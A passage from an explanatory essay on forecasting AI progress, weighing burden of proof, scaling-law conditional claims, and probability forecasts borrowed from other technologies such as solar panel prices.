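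It seems fairer to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the more specific claim. A forecast that progress will stop in 2027 needs as much justification as a forecast that it will reach 90% in 2028. The claim that progress might stop needs very little, but it is too vague to use as a forecast.

People often have to make decisions before either side has proved its case. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that research institutions should prepare for continued progress, because current AI already requires the same reforms and waiting would leave institutions with bigger changes to make in less time if progress continues. This is a good argument for reforms that are useful anyway, but it isn't evidence that progress will continue. It also doesn't apply to every decision. A company that dismissed its call-centre staff because it expected a better chatbot would lose a great deal if the chatbot never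 came.

### What each argument allows a forecaster to claim

A record of past progress supports predictions about the near future. The invented company could say that next year's chatbot will probably get through more of its test conversations than this year's. It should say much less about 2030, especially since its record covers only four years.

Knowing the cause of a trend supports a conditional claim. In the earlier worked example, if a developer with a loss of 2.20 quadruples her compute, balances model size and data, and otherwise keeps her method the same, she should expect a loss of about 2.13. That claim can be true even if she never gets the compute. Predicting when she will reach that loss also requires a forecast of her budget, and predicting how well her model will converse requires a tested relation between loss and conversational skill.

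The history of other technologies supports a forecast in the form of a probability distribution. Under the borrowed assumptions, the company could give an 80% chance that in 2030 its chatbot will average between 3.4 and 29 hours before contradicting itself. Farmer and Lafond made such a forecast for solar panels. They used 33 years of price changes and expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, but gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

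The sceptics' past mistakes are a reason not to treat a plateau as certain, and to ask the next sceptic for a better argument than the ones that failed. Those mistakes don't support predicting any particular score or date.
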